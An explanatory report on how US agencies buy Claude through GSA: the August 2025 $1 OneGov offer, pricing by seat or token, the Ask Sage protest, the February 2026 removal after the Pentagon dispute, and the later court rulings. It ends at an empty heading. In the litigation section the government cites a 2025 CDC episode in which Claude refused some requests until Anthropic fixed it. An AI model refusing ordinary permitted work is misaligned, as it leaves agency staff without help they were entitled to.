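# Anthropic's agreements with the US General Services Administration, from the $1 offer of August 2025 to the 40% discount of October 2026

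## How does the US government buy AI through the General Services Administration?

The General Services Administration (GSA) manages the US government's buildings and negotiates contracts that other government bodies can buy from. Claude, an AI model from the company Anthropic, became available through those contracts in August 2025, and federal agencies could at first buy it for a nominal $1. GSA dropped Claude in February 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and restored it in April under a court order. On 27 October 2026, GSA announced a new agreement that takes 40% off the price of metered use.

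GSA buys products and services for other government agencies. In September 2026 it said it oversees more than $126 billion of them through federal contracts. AI is a small, recent addition to a purchasing system that GSA built for office furniture, vehicles and ordinary software, and agencies get Claude under much the same rules as those products.

### The Multiple Award Schedule

The most important contracts here are those in the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), which are long-term and government-wide and list commercial products at pre-negotiated prices. (The schedule's older name, the Federal Supply Schedule, still appears in the ordering rules.) "Multiple award" means that GSA gives contracts to many suppliers, including direct competitors. GSA put schedule sales at over $52.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Federal agencies are the main customers, but some state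 and local bodies can also buy from the schedule.

A supplier offers its products to GSA, which negotiates the prices, decides that they are fair and reasonable, and lists them. Any eligible body can then order at those prices. Under the current rules, GSA's *Ordering under the Federal Supply Schedule*, the buyer does not have to judge the price again or recheck that the supplier is fit to hold a government contract. It may still ask for a bigger discount.

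A schedule contract is therefore closer to a price list than to a purchase. An agency commits money only when it places an order, and it decides for itself whether to order and how much. When GSA announces an agreement with an AI company, agencies learn what they would pay, but it may be a year or more before anyone knows how much they will spend.

GSA also removes contracts from the list. It reported eliminating about 1,600 schedule contracts in fiscal 2025, for reasons including weak sales and failure to comply with the terms (GSA, 2026). In the same fiscal year, on 5 August 2025, it announced that it had added Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT (GSA, 2025).

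### What OneGov added

A schedule listing does not guarantee the government a good or consistent price. Agencies have historically bought software through resellers, which are companies that hold a GSA contract and sell other makers' products through it. Each agency negotiated its own deal, and GSA says its spending data show agencies paying widely different amounts for identical software.

OneGov is GSA's attempt to fix that. When GSA launched the programme in April 2025, it proposed to deal directly with technology makers and negotiate one price for the whole government. Its bargaining power comes from the size of federal spending on information technology, which *OneGov IT*, GSA's guide for buyers and sellers, puts at more than $100 billion a year. GSA wants makers to treat that sum as the budget of a single customer. By August 2026 the catalogue held 22 discounts, including 70% off Adobe's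 document software and several AI models for a dollar or less.

A OneGov agreement sets the price, and in most cases the agency still orders through a schedule contract. Resellers used to stand between GSA and the manufacturer. Lawrence Hale, a senior GSA official for technology purchasing, said the aim was to "flip that relationship" by working with manufacturers, according to FedScoop, a news outlet on government technology. The manufacturer now agrees on the price with GSA. Although GSA calls these relationships "direct," resellers remain involved, handling the sale and any help the agency needs afterwards.

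Resellers are useful because selling to the federal government takes experience that many technology companies lack. Firms such as Carahsoft, CDW-G and Iron Bow specialise in it. They handle payment terms and compliance, supply staff with security clearances, and help fit products into agencies' existing systems. GSA acknowledges that it ran many of the early OneGov offers through resellers, and calls this a deliberate transition towards direct contracts with the makers. The $1 offer for Claude was one of these early offers. GSA agreed the price with Anthropic, but Carahsoft told buyers that the deal was available exclusively on its own schedule contract.

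### From wanting Claude to using it

A hypothetical federal agency has 2,000 staff and decides benefits claims. Its case workers spend much of the day reading long files, and the agency thinks Claude could summarise them.

The agency could buy Claude in several forms. Claude Enterprise is Anthropic's commercial product for organisations, which employees log in to and use directly. Claude for Government is a separate service for public bodies, authorised for sensitive unclassified work. It has nearly all the features of the commercial version, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). The Claude API lets an organisation's own software send requests to Claude. The agency's programmers could use it to build summaries into the claims system, and case workers might never open a separate chat window.

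Before the agency can order any of these, it needs funds from Congress that it may lawfully spend on software. A contracting officer, the official authorized to sign for the government, must also be willing to commit those funds.

GSA then lists the offer on *Buy SI*, its public page of AI offers ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI). In late November 2026, the entry for Claude Enterprise showed the 40% discount and included instructions for agencies to contact a reseller. Anthropic says agencies can also get the discount by buying from it directly.

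The agency cannot simply ring up a reseller and order, unless the purchase is very small. For the smallest purchases it may choose any schedule contractor that meets the need, and even pay with a government purchase card. Above that, it has to look at what at least three contractors offer, or else invite quotations. For large orders it must publish its request on GSA's eBuy website or send it to enough contractors to expect three replies. OneGov changes none of this. GSA tells agencies that they must still obtain quotes and document their orders, even though it has already negotiated the price. (The same guidance cites a part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules, that no longer holds the details. GSA moved them into its own acquisition manual from 3 November 2025, as the National Law Review explained.)

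Under GSA rules, an agency that wants Claude in particular can't insist on it unless the product is essential to the agency's needs and market research indicates that similar products would not do. The agency has to put its reasons on file. If it also wants to buy from a single contractor without competition, it must write a justification, and for a large order it must normally publish that justification within 14 days of the award. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are listed on the same GSA page as Claude, so our benefits agency would have to explain why they would not do. It would be easier to describe the task (summarise claim files accurately, within these security limits) and let sellers of different models compete. GSA gives roughly that advice, telling agencies to define the problem before they choose a product.

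An agency that expects to order repeatedly can set up a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement under a schedule contract. It must then review the agreement every year and, as part of that review, consider whether it could get a better discount.

Even after the agency has ordered Claude, it may not be able to use it, because Claude runs on computers outside the agency and claim files are full of personal information. FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government data, grades them by the harm that a breach or failure could do. Moderate is for systems where that harm would be serious, such as significant financial loss or damage to an agency's operations, but would not include death or physical injury. Nearly 80% of the services FedRAMP has certified are at this level, according to its *Important Considerations*. High is for the government's most sensitive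 unclassified data, often in law enforcement, emergency services or health, where the harm could be severe or catastrophic. FedRAMP does not cover classified information.

New FedRAMP rules replace these levels with classes A to D, and FedScoop reported that the rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027. The rules contain no official conversion table, but *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together*, by the audit firm Schellman, matches Low, Moderate and High to classes B, C and D. Anthropic still used the old names in October 2026.

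The customer agency decides which level its data requires. Our benefits agency might choose Moderate for routine letters and High for files containing medical records. The choice affects which Claude product it can use, because Anthropic's products do not all have the same authorisation.

After FedRAMP approves a service, the agency must still issue its own Authority to Operate, a formal decision by its officials to accept the risk of running that service with particular data. People confuse the two approvals so often that FedRAMP now calls its own a "certification", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. An agency can save effort by drawing on another agency's work on the same service. The remaining steps are administrative. The agency creates the accounts, decides who gets one, and tells staff what they may and may not paste in.

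An agency that only wants to try out AI models can avoid much of this by using USAi, GSA's platform for testing and using models from several companies. GSA launched it in August 2025 with tools for chat, writing code and summarising documents, so that agencies could compare models before buying any. Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, argues in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) that GSA handles the acquisition and testing, which he called "most of the boring work", and spares each agency an authorisation process that can last months. USAi was free at first, but agencies now pay for it.

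### Tokens and three ways to charge

How much money should the benefits agency set aside? That depends on what the seller counts.

A seller can charge a flat fee per agency regardless of staff numbers, a fee per user (often called a "seat"), or a fee based on use, which the industry calls consumption-based pricing. For language models, sellers measure use in tokens, which are units of text about the length of a short word or part of one. They count both the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. A case worker who asks Claude to reword a sentence uses a few dozen tokens, while one who gives it a 200-page claim file may use a hundred thousand or more.

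GSA's catalogue has included all three kinds of pricing. In August 2026 it listed ChatGPT at $1 per agency and Claude at $1 per user. Under the October 2026 agreement, agencies pay for Claude by the token, at 40% below list price (the seller's published price before any discount). The table applies these prices to the imaginary agency, treating each as the price for one year. It assumes the agency uses enough tokens to cost $100,000 at list price, which is an invented figure.

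| Way to charge | Price | Bill for 2,000 staff | Bill if they use twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee per agency | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Fee per user | $1 per user | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Charge for use | 40% off list price | $60,000 | $120,000 |

The first two prices are promotional, so the table doesn't show how normal AI prices compare. The last column is more useful because the type of fee determines who bears the cost when staff use the model heavily. The seller bears it under a flat fee or a per-user fee with no usage limit, while the agency bears it when the seller charges for use. In that case, a discount lowers the price of each token but doesn't cap the total bill.

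Charging for use does reduce the risk for a cautious buyer. GSA's September 2026 agreement with OpenAI uses the same method, and GSA stressed that agencies pay no access fee and make no commitment to spend. An agency that tries the product and dislikes it therefore owes very little. Under a per-user fee, the agency would also pay for employees who never log in.

Federal agencies have to plan their budgets well ahead, but token bills are hard to forecast. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites the research firm Gartner, which blames sellers for being unclear about how they calculate and bill tokens. She also quotes Tracy Woo, an analyst at the rival firm Forrester, who warns that "a small group of power users can drive a disproportionate share of costs". At the benefits agency, a few programmers who leave Claude working through old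 code all day could outspend hundreds of case workers, and the budget office could not predict this from a headcount.

GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption reports regularly. A limit protects the budget, but an agency that underestimates its usage may have to cut staff off or find more money partway through the year, after staff have come to rely on the tool.

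## What did agencies get for $1 under the August 2025 agreement?

Federal agencies first bought Claude under the OneGov agreement of August 2025, for a nominal $1 that was not based on token use. GSA advertised the deal as access to Anthropic's frontier models for all three branches of government, but the reseller's published terms were narrower.

### A listing, then a price cut

On 5 August 2025, GSA announced that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini had joined the Multiple Award Schedule. The listing mainly saved agencies time. Without it, they would ordinarily have spent months negotiating their own terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025).

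Anthropic didn't need its own schedule contract for this because GSA had added Claude Enterprise (then called Claude for Enterprise) and Claude for Government to an existing Carahsoft contract in July, alongside products from more than 300 other companies. These details come from *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), a ruling by the Government Accountability Office, which hears companies' protests about federal contracts.

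Anthropic hinted at the $1 offer in *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude*, which mentioned "offering unique pricing". GSA announced the offer on 12 August, a week after the listing. It made only a small legal change, modifying the Carahsoft contract again, this time to revise the price list.

### What GSA promised

Under the terms GSA announced, every eligible agency could use both Claude Enterprise and Claude for Government for up to a year. Anthropic would provide technical support to help agencies start using them. Agencies would also get the company's frontier models (the industry's term for the most capable models at the time), with continuous updates.

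Executive agencies could order through the schedule. Congress and the courts had to approve the offer for themselves, and GSA told them to order through their own contracts on the same terms.

The two products suited different work. Claude Enterprise could search the web and connect to an agency's documents and to office software such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Claude for Government was authorised at FedRAMP High, so agencies could also use it for law enforcement records and financial data. The imaginary benefits agency in the previous section would have wanted Claude for Government for most of its case work, because its files contain medical records.

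The $1 price was clearly close to free compared with Anthropic's ordinary rates, which it lists on a help page for public-sector customers that seems to date from the first half of 2026. Claude for Government cost $60 per user per month, with usage limits but no extra charge for tokens. Claude Enterprise cost $20 per user per month plus the tokens. At those rates, the benefits agency would pay $1.44 million a year to give all its staff Claude for Government. Few agencies would buy an account for everyone at that price, so this figure overstates what a typical agency saved.

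"Up to" a full year mattered too. Carahsoft set one closing date for everybody, 10 August 2026, and both the offer and the access ended then. An agency that signed up in February 2026 would have had six months, and it might have spent much of that on its own security approval. (GSA later moved the closing date, in the end to 31 October 2026.)

### The reseller's small print

In its purchase guide, *GSA OneGov Initiative*, Carahsoft repeated the promise of frontier models, but a few lines later it limited the offer to "Haiku and Sonnet base models only".

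At the time, Anthropic sold Claude in three sizes. Haiku was the smallest and cheapest, Sonnet was in the middle, and Opus was the largest and most capable. The $1 offer left out Opus. Anthropic released a new version, Opus 4.1, to paying customers on 5 August 2025, the same day that GSA announced the schedule listing. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reports that the model scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in software, and improved on its predecessor at research and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.1* ranks it sixth of the 133 models that the research group was tracking at the time, based on their combined results on many tests.

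Not having Opus would probably have made little difference to the benefits agency when it summarised claim files. It might have mattered to the agency's programmers, because Anthropic advertised the biggest gains on long coding tasks.

Carahsoft presumably used "base models" to mean the standard versions of Haiku and Sonnet. AI researchers normally use the term for a model that its developer has not yet trained to follow instructions, which would be useless to a case worker.

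The guide is just about consistent with GSA's announcement, since Sonnet could be called a frontier model and agencies could have received each new Sonnet and Haiku as Anthropic released it. But GSA did not mention any limit, and an official who had read only its press release would reasonably have expected Opus.

Carahsoft's guide already included the limit when it was online by 27 August 2025, about two weeks after the announcement. The guide is undated but gives the original closing date. In a later edition, online by mid-July 2026, Carahsoft changed the closing date to 30 September and kept both the promise and the limit.

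The restriction on Opus probably applied to the $1 offer rather than to Claude for Government in general. Anthropic told public-sector customers in 2026 that it updated Claude for Government with its latest commercial models, and did not mention excluding Opus. It is unclear whether Anthropic actually blocked Opus for agencies that had paid $1.

The offer also seems to have left out the Claude API. GSA and Carahsoft named only the two products, and when Anthropic announced the October 2026 agreement, it said the discount covered every form of Claude "for the first time". So the benefits agency could not have built Claude into its claims system for $1. Its case workers would have had to open Claude separately and give it the files.

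Two of Anthropic's newer tools, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, reached Claude for Government only in July 2026, as a public test version, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026). Claude Code writes and edits software, and Claude Cowork works directly with the files on an employee's computer. Before that release, an agency that needed Claude Code in a FedRAMP-authorised environment had to use it through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

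### Who could buy, and from whom

Carahsoft offered the $1 price to federal civilian agencies and to bodies in the legislative and judicial branches. The offer excluded the military. The Department of Defense already had a separate agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government*. On its help page, Anthropic also excluded defence contractors, federally funded research centres, and state and local governments, all of which paid the standard price.

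Carahsoft said the $1 deal was available exclusively through its own schedule contract. This seems to conflict with GSA's instruction that Congress and the courts should use their own contracts. Perhaps Carahsoft meant only that no other schedule contractor could sell at that price. GSA's catalogue still mentioned "other designated contract vehicles" a year later.

### $1 per agency or $1 per user?

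The documents differ on what the dollar bought. GSA wrote "$1 Per Agency" in its announcement, while Carahsoft wrote "Price per organization" in its guide and repeated it under each of the two products on its web page *OneGov Initiative*. An agency that wanted both products may therefore have owed $2. Outside observers, including Centre Law Group in *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (2025), understood the offer the same way.

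By August 2026, however, GSA was listing Claude at "$1 per User" in its OneGov catalogue. The same page priced ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity per agency and xAI's Grok per organisation, so "per User" was not GSA's default wording. Two trade press reports the following month, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) and *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026), also described a per-user deal. Will's report cited an update to a website, so it adds little independent evidence.

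Anthropic's help page gave yet another version of the terms, "$1/month" for Claude for Government only. It did not specify whether the monthly charge was per agency or per user. The other prices on the page are monthly charges per user, so this one may have been too.

The launch price was almost certainly per agency, since GSA and the seller both put that in writing. The evidence for 2026 conflicts, because Carahsoft still wrote "per organization" that summer while GSA wrote "per User". GSA may have made a mistake in its catalogue, or the terms may have changed, perhaps when Claude returned to the schedule in April 2026, and Carahsoft never corrected its guide. The revised price list in Carahsoft's contract should settle the question for the original offer, but in its ruling GAO describes the price only as $1 for one year.

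The benefits agency would have paid little on any reading: $1 on the first, $2,000 on the second, and $24,000 over a year if the charge was monthly for each user. Even the largest of these is less than 2% of $1.44 million.

### The rival offers

OpenAI announced a $1 deal the week before Anthropic did. Google announced a deal later in August, and xAI, the maker of Grok, did so in September. The table gives the terms that GSA announced in 2025.

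| Company | Price | Duration | What the agency got |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | One year | ChatGPT Enterprise, training, and unlimited use of advanced models for a further 60 days |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | Up to one year | Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and technical support |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Through 2026 | Gemini for Government, including search, image and video generation, and tools for building AI agents |
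| xAI | $0.42 per organisation | 18 months, to March 2027 | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, with dedicated engineers to help agencies set them up |

The offers' other terms were more important than their prices. GSA advertised xAI's 42 cents as the lowest price to date, but no agency would choose between these products to save 58 cents. xAI's offer explicitly included Grok 4, its leading model, while Anthropic's left out Opus. But xAI reserved higher usage limits and subscriptions built to FedRAMP standards for agencies that upgraded. GSA promised unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models only for the extra 60 days, which suggests that OpenAI limited their use during the main year. Of the packages GSA described, Google's was the broadest, with the research tool NotebookLM and ready-made AI agents as well as the Gemini models.

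Anthropic's offer covered more of the government than OpenAI's. In February 2026, GSA listed ChatGPT's $1 price for the executive branch only, and Google's offer for all federal bodies. Google's and xAI's offers outlasted both $1 deals. In late November 2026, GSA still listed Google's at 47 cents and xAI's at 42 cents.

### Why sell for a dollar?

In their public statements, Anthropic and GSA talked about access. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said the government shouldn't have to choose between capability and affordability. Michael Rigas, GSA's acting administrator, called the deal proof that the United States was adopting AI "boldly, responsibly, and at scale". Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* reports that Anthropic also spoke of "removing cost barriers".

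Constellation Research's *Anthropic matches OpenAI $1 deal for US government* (2025) described the nearly free deals as a bet by OpenAI and Anthropic that profitable government contracts would follow. TechRadar's *Anthropic takes the fight to ChatGPT* likewise described AI companies rushing to get their models adopted.

The bet makes sense given how agencies buy software. Much of the cost of adopting a product comes before anyone uses it: officials review the security, set up accounts and train staff. An agency that has done all this for Claude can renew with little further effort, but would have to repeat a good part of it for a competitor. Employees also get used to a tool. If even a modest share of the agencies that paid $1 later pay something like the normal price, the seller can recover the cost of the trial. (Whether agencies did become dependent on Claude is a separate question, which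 a later section takes up.)

A $1 order was also easy to place, because it probably fell under the lighter rules for the smallest purchases. An agency would have had to make some kind of comparison before spending $1.44 million on Claude.

Because agencies paid only $1, Anthropic had to cover the cost of heavy use. It limited that cost by excluding Opus, its most expensive model, and setting a closing date. OpenAI had already offered ChatGPT for $1, so any rival that charged full price risked losing agencies before they had tried its product.

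### The protest

The loudest critic was Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force who ran Ask Sage, a company that sells AI services to government. On 15 August 2025, three days after the announcement, Ask Sage filed protests with GAO against the Anthropic and OpenAI deals. Ask Sage had an interest in the outcome because its own products had been on the same Carahsoft contract since September 2024, and its customers could now get Claude for a dollar.

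Chaillan's best argument was about the future price. He said in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) that the deals lasted one year, with "no clear understanding" of the years after that. He was right, because GSA and Anthropic announced no price for the second year. An agency deciding whether to build its work around Claude could not tell what it would owe once the offer ended. Ask Sage warned that this would lock agencies in to one supplier. GSA says in its answers to common questions that OneGov doesn't create lock-in because agencies remain free to choose other products. They are free to do so, but they would still bear the cost of switching.

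Chaillan's security complaints were weaker against Claude. He said the products in these deals had not gone through FedRAMP, which was true of Claude Enterprise. But the $1 also covered Claude for Government, which supported work at FedRAMP High. Ask Sage also objected that the products did not meet the export rules for military technology. Anthropic itself says customers may process data covered by those rules only through Amazon's cloud. That would have been a serious gap for a defence agency but irrelevant to an agency that decides benefits claims.

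He also questioned whether the price was legal. He argued that federal purchasing rules require the government to pay commercial prices, based on a catalogue or the market, and that nobody sells a large organisation a year of an AI service for $1. Ask Sage added that GSA had signed with a reseller, although the purpose of OneGov was to deal directly with the maker.

GAO dismissed the Anthropic protest on 18 December 2025 without ruling on any of this. GSA had created the offer by modifying an existing contract, and GAO does not generally review such changes. It makes an exception when a modification goes beyond the scope of the original contract, but only a company that could bid for the contract may raise that objection. Ask Sage did not qualify because it was only one of Carahsoft's suppliers. GAO dismissed the OpenAI protest in nearly identical words.

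Chaillan responded that GSA was using "exploitative loopholes" to get around competition rules, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). The $1 price stayed on Carahsoft's contract, and GAO never decided whether it was a proper commercial price.

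## Why did GSA remove Claude in February 2026, and how did it return?

GSA removed Claude because President Trump told every federal agency to stop using it, after Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over its military use. When GSA announced the removal, it did not complain about the price, the product or how civilian agencies had used it. GSA restored Claude five weeks later because a federal judge had blocked the president's order.

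### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, before the $1 offer. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work with different safeguards from the civilian ones. Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Both sides accept these facts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

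The ban was only a contract term. Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or see what the department asks Claude to do. While the ban was in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted a new term allowing it to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

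Anthropic's reasons were partly practical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet run weapons reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, a promise to stay within the law would not restrain the department much. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

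The Defense Department held that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also worried that a military operation could depend on a call to the company. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits.

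The practical stakes look smaller than either side's language suggested. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the department wanted mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had never affected a government mission. Both statements appear in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology*. If both were true, the department was refusing a ban on things it did not plan to do. It may still have had good reason to refuse, since other suppliers could have asked for their own limits.

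Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that it was essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, pointing out that the threats contradicted each other because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable.

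### The president's order

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology and that the government would not do business with the company again. He gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months to phase out the technology.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The judge noted in the March opinion, reposted as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that neither man cited a law that gave him this power.

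The president's order arose from a dispute about weapons, but it also covered agencies that had no part in that dispute. The judge gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which could no longer have used Claude to design its website. The imaginary benefits agency from the earlier sections would have lost its file summaries.

### What GSA ended

GSA responded the same day. It announced two removals in a press statement, and an official separately announced the end of the $1 offer.

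GSA removed Claude from USAi and told agencies that the suspension took effect immediately. Agencies that were using USAi to compare Claude with its rivals had to continue without Claude.

GSA also removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule. This was more serious, because agencies could no longer order Claude through the schedule even at full price. GSA gave none of its usual reasons for dropping a contract. It said it was supporting the president's directive, and its administrator, Edward Forst, spoke of "rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security".

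Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, the Federal Acquisition Service, announced in a tweet that GSA had terminated Anthropic's OneGov deal, ending the $1 offer. GSA's press statement did not mention the termination, and Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reports it separately from the two removals. The termination ended the offer for Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch, although Trump had addressed his order to federal agencies.

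### Treasury, State and Health and Human Services

On Monday 2 March, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent posted that the department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. By the end of the week, its staff could no longer access the models.

State Department staff received internal messages telling them to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and to remove it as a subcontractor. The sums may have been small. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* found one $18,960 order that the department's consular affairs bureau had placed that February.

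The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had the most to undo. It had given Claude to all its staff in December under the $1 offer, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. On the day of Trump's post, less than three months after that rollout, its deputy chief AI officer emailed staff that HHS was "disabling enterprise Claude" and would preserve their history. The following Monday, HHS told employees to identify where they depended on Claude and look for alternatives. They could still use ChatGPT and Gemini.

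Other agencies moved just as fast, and few seem to have used the six months. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude for Government, and Homeland Security officials ordered a firewall block on Anthropic's tools. Companies that sold to the government reacted too. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

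### The injunction of 26 March

Anthropic sued GSA and other defendants on 9 March in the federal court for the Northern District of California (case 26-cv-01996-RFL). On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side while a case continues. To grant it, she had to find that Anthropic would probably win.

The injunction stopped the agencies from carrying out the president's directive, Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, and one of two formal designations of the company as a supply-chain risk. It also covered the agencies' officers and employees (PPC Land, *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*, 2026), but Trump was not a defendant.

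Lin relied on several legal grounds:

- **Free speech.** The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for criticising it. The Defense Department's own records gave Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation.
- **Due process.** The government gave Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond before it acted.
- **The designation law itself.** Congress wrote it for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Lin saw no reason to think that a company which openly insists on restrictions would become a saboteur. The department had also skipped steps that the law requires, such as considering milder measures.

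The judge's injunction left the Defense Department free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers, a right Anthropic had never disputed. Every agency could still make any lawful choice that had been open to it before the president's post, so GSA could in principle have dropped Claude again for an ordinary purchasing reason. The injunction also did not cover the other supply-chain designation, which Anthropic was challenging in a different court.

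Lin delayed the order for seven days so that the government could ask an appeals court to step in. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the injunction took effect.

### GSA's reversal

On 3 April, GSA withdrew its February announcement and said it was restoring Anthropic's technology to the "status quo in effect prior to February 27, 2026". Claude would return to the Multiple Award Schedule, to GSA's own chat tool and to its "external facing services", which presumably include USAi. The only reason GSA gave was the injunction.

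The statement did not mention the $1 offer, though a return to the earlier position should have included it. Listings from Carahsoft and GSA that summer show that the offer did come back, at some point between early April and mid-July.

An agency that had already signed up lost about five weeks of its trial, but GSA's later extensions more than made up for that.

### Two supply-chain designations

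On 4 March, Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, each declaring the company a supply-chain risk under a different law. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. News reports often describe a single "designation", which makes the rulings look more contradictory than they are.

| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence purchasing law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
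| What it restricts | Anthropic's products in the military's national security systems | Claude in the Defense Department's information systems, including use by contractors |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2-1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | Struck down | In force, but Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

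The government handed over its records before Lin gave her final ruling on the section 3252 designation, and she called them "slim". The whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision.

Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later backed away from this claim because Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, which is possible because only Anthropic can train a new Claude. But the department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before they use it, and the government's records contained no explanation of why those tests would miss tampering.

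The department's behaviour also weakened its case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei by email that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this argument because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody had called the company a risk until the quarrel became public.

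The government also raised one incident at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some requests in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She struck down the section 3252 designation and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the president's directive, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She found that GSA, Treasury and State had acted unlawfully, because federal law does not let agencies impose sanctions without legal authority. She did not find that HHS had, because its records did not show that disabling Claude was a final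 decision.

Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not argued it fully enough.

In the section 4713 case, by contrast, the appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic twice. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to MeriTalk. On 25 September it upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude in its systems as a security risk under the 2018 law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found no breach of Anthropic's constitutional rights. Judge Karen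 LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The courts disagreed partly because their cases differed in scope. Lin was judging a government-wide ban and a boycott by defence contractors, while the appeals court was judging what one department could do about its own systems. Judges usually defer more to the military on decisions of that kind. But scope does not explain why only one court found retaliation, since Hegseth signed both letters on the same day over the same dispute.

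Anthropic relied on that conflict when it asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It also argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse published the article. The section 4713 designation applies in the meantime.

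The section 3252 designation no longer has any effect, but that litigation isn't quite over either. The government's appeal of the March injunction has been on hold since April while the Washington case proceeds. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment.

### Why GSA could sign a new agreement in October

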